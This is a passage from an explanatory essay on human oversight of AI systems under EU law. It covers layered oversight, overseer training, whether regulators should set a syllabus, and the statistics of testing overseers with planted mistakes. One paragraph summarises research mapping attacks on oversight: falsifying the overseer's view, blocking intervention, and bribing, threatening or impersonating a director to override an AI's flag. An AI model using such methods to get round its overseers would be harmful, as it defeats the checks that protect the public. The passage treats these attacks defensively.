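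Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight often needs several layers. One person corrects individual decisions as they happen, others look for problems across weeks of results, and others check that the company is obeying the law. A chlorine doser that drifts by 1% a week may look normal on every shift, but after six months it would add about a quarter too much or too little chlorine. The overseer on shift can't be expected to catch this, and more training won't help much if nobody has the job of reading the weekly figures. Article 26 requires companies to monitor their systems and keep automatic logs for at least six months, so the evidence should exist, but the article doesn't require anyone to learn how to interpret that evidence.

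In the same framework, oversight can have more than one goal, such as safety first and efficiency second. A company could start by writing that ranking into the overseer's job description, so that the overseer at least knows which goal the company puts first.

Attacks on the overseer are another gap. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a computer system that someone might attack. The team includes staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. An attacker could falsify what the overseer sees, block the command to intervene, or bribe or threaten the overseer. The paper maps possible attacks but does not measure how common they are. For example, a caller claiming to be a director might order an overseer to approve a transfer that the AI has flagged. Safety and obedience would appear to conflict, and an overseer who has never rehearsed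 such a call may well obey. A course could include this call and teach overseers to ring back on a known number.

Ditz and colleagues' model of oversight also includes an advisory board from outside the organisation, which supplies guidelines on the overseer's goals. None of the rules in the table requires one. Such a board could help when an overseer's duty to the public conflicts with a manager's instructions, because the overseer could cite guidelines that the manager did not write. The board's members would need to know the work, or the guidelines would be too vague to use during a night shift.

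### Whether the law should set the syllabus

The first argument for a detailed syllabus is that companies fail to share some lessons. The lesson from Davis-Besse in 1977, for example, never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. A company that runs 20 delivery drones may also never have a serious accident of its own to learn from. A regulator that sets a syllabus can add such incidents to every company's training.

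A common syllabus also protects careful companies from cheaper rivals. If a good course takes each overseer off shift for ten days a year, a competitor that uses a one-hour video instead saves nearly all of that cost, and its customers will not notice the difference until something goes wrong. Overseers benefit too, because they can show a new employer what they have learned.

There are also good reasons to let employers decide what to teach. A syllabus set by law may suit a system at first but be out of date after the next software update. The jobs have little in common, and someone who approves a car's detour needs different knowledge from someone who reviews an AI's shortlist of job applicants. Detailed rules can exclude capable people. An experienced bus dispatcher without a technical qualification may judge better than a new engineering graduate whether a stranded vehicle should cross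 a white line, but the German rules, as Noerr describes them, would favour the graduate. A legally required exam could narrow what instructors teach, as it can in nuclear power.

The case for freedom is weaker where nobody checks the results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why checking is difficult. A checklist takes little work, but a company can complete it and still have overseers who miss the AI's mistakes. Testing whether overseers catch mistakes is more informative, but it takes much more work, and the result may not hold for another system or workplace.

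Measuring how well overseers catch mistakes takes a lot of work. If an AI makes one mistake in every 500 decisions, an inspector who waits for 100 real mistakes will need about 50,000 decisions. The inspector could plant mistakes instead, but would need more than a handful. If an overseer catches eight out of ten, their true success rate could, by ordinary statistical standards, be between about 44% and 97%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A large company could plant 100 mistakes over a year, spread among a dozen overseers. This would measure its training programme reasonably well but reveal little about any one overseer. A small company might not be able to plant that many.

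It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The law could require every overseer in a field to have practised certain situations, including some in which stopping the machine costs money and at least one in which stopping it does harm. Employers would build the exercises around their own machines, since they know how those machines fail. Regulators would plant mistakes at a sample of companies each year and publish the results without names, so that small companies could learn from them too.

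The EU could do part of this without another law. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national governments are represented, must recommend common objectives for AI literacy. Neither the guidelines nor the objectives would be binding like a licence condition. But if either included a list of situations to practise, inspectors could ask about those, which would be more useful than asking for an organisational chart.
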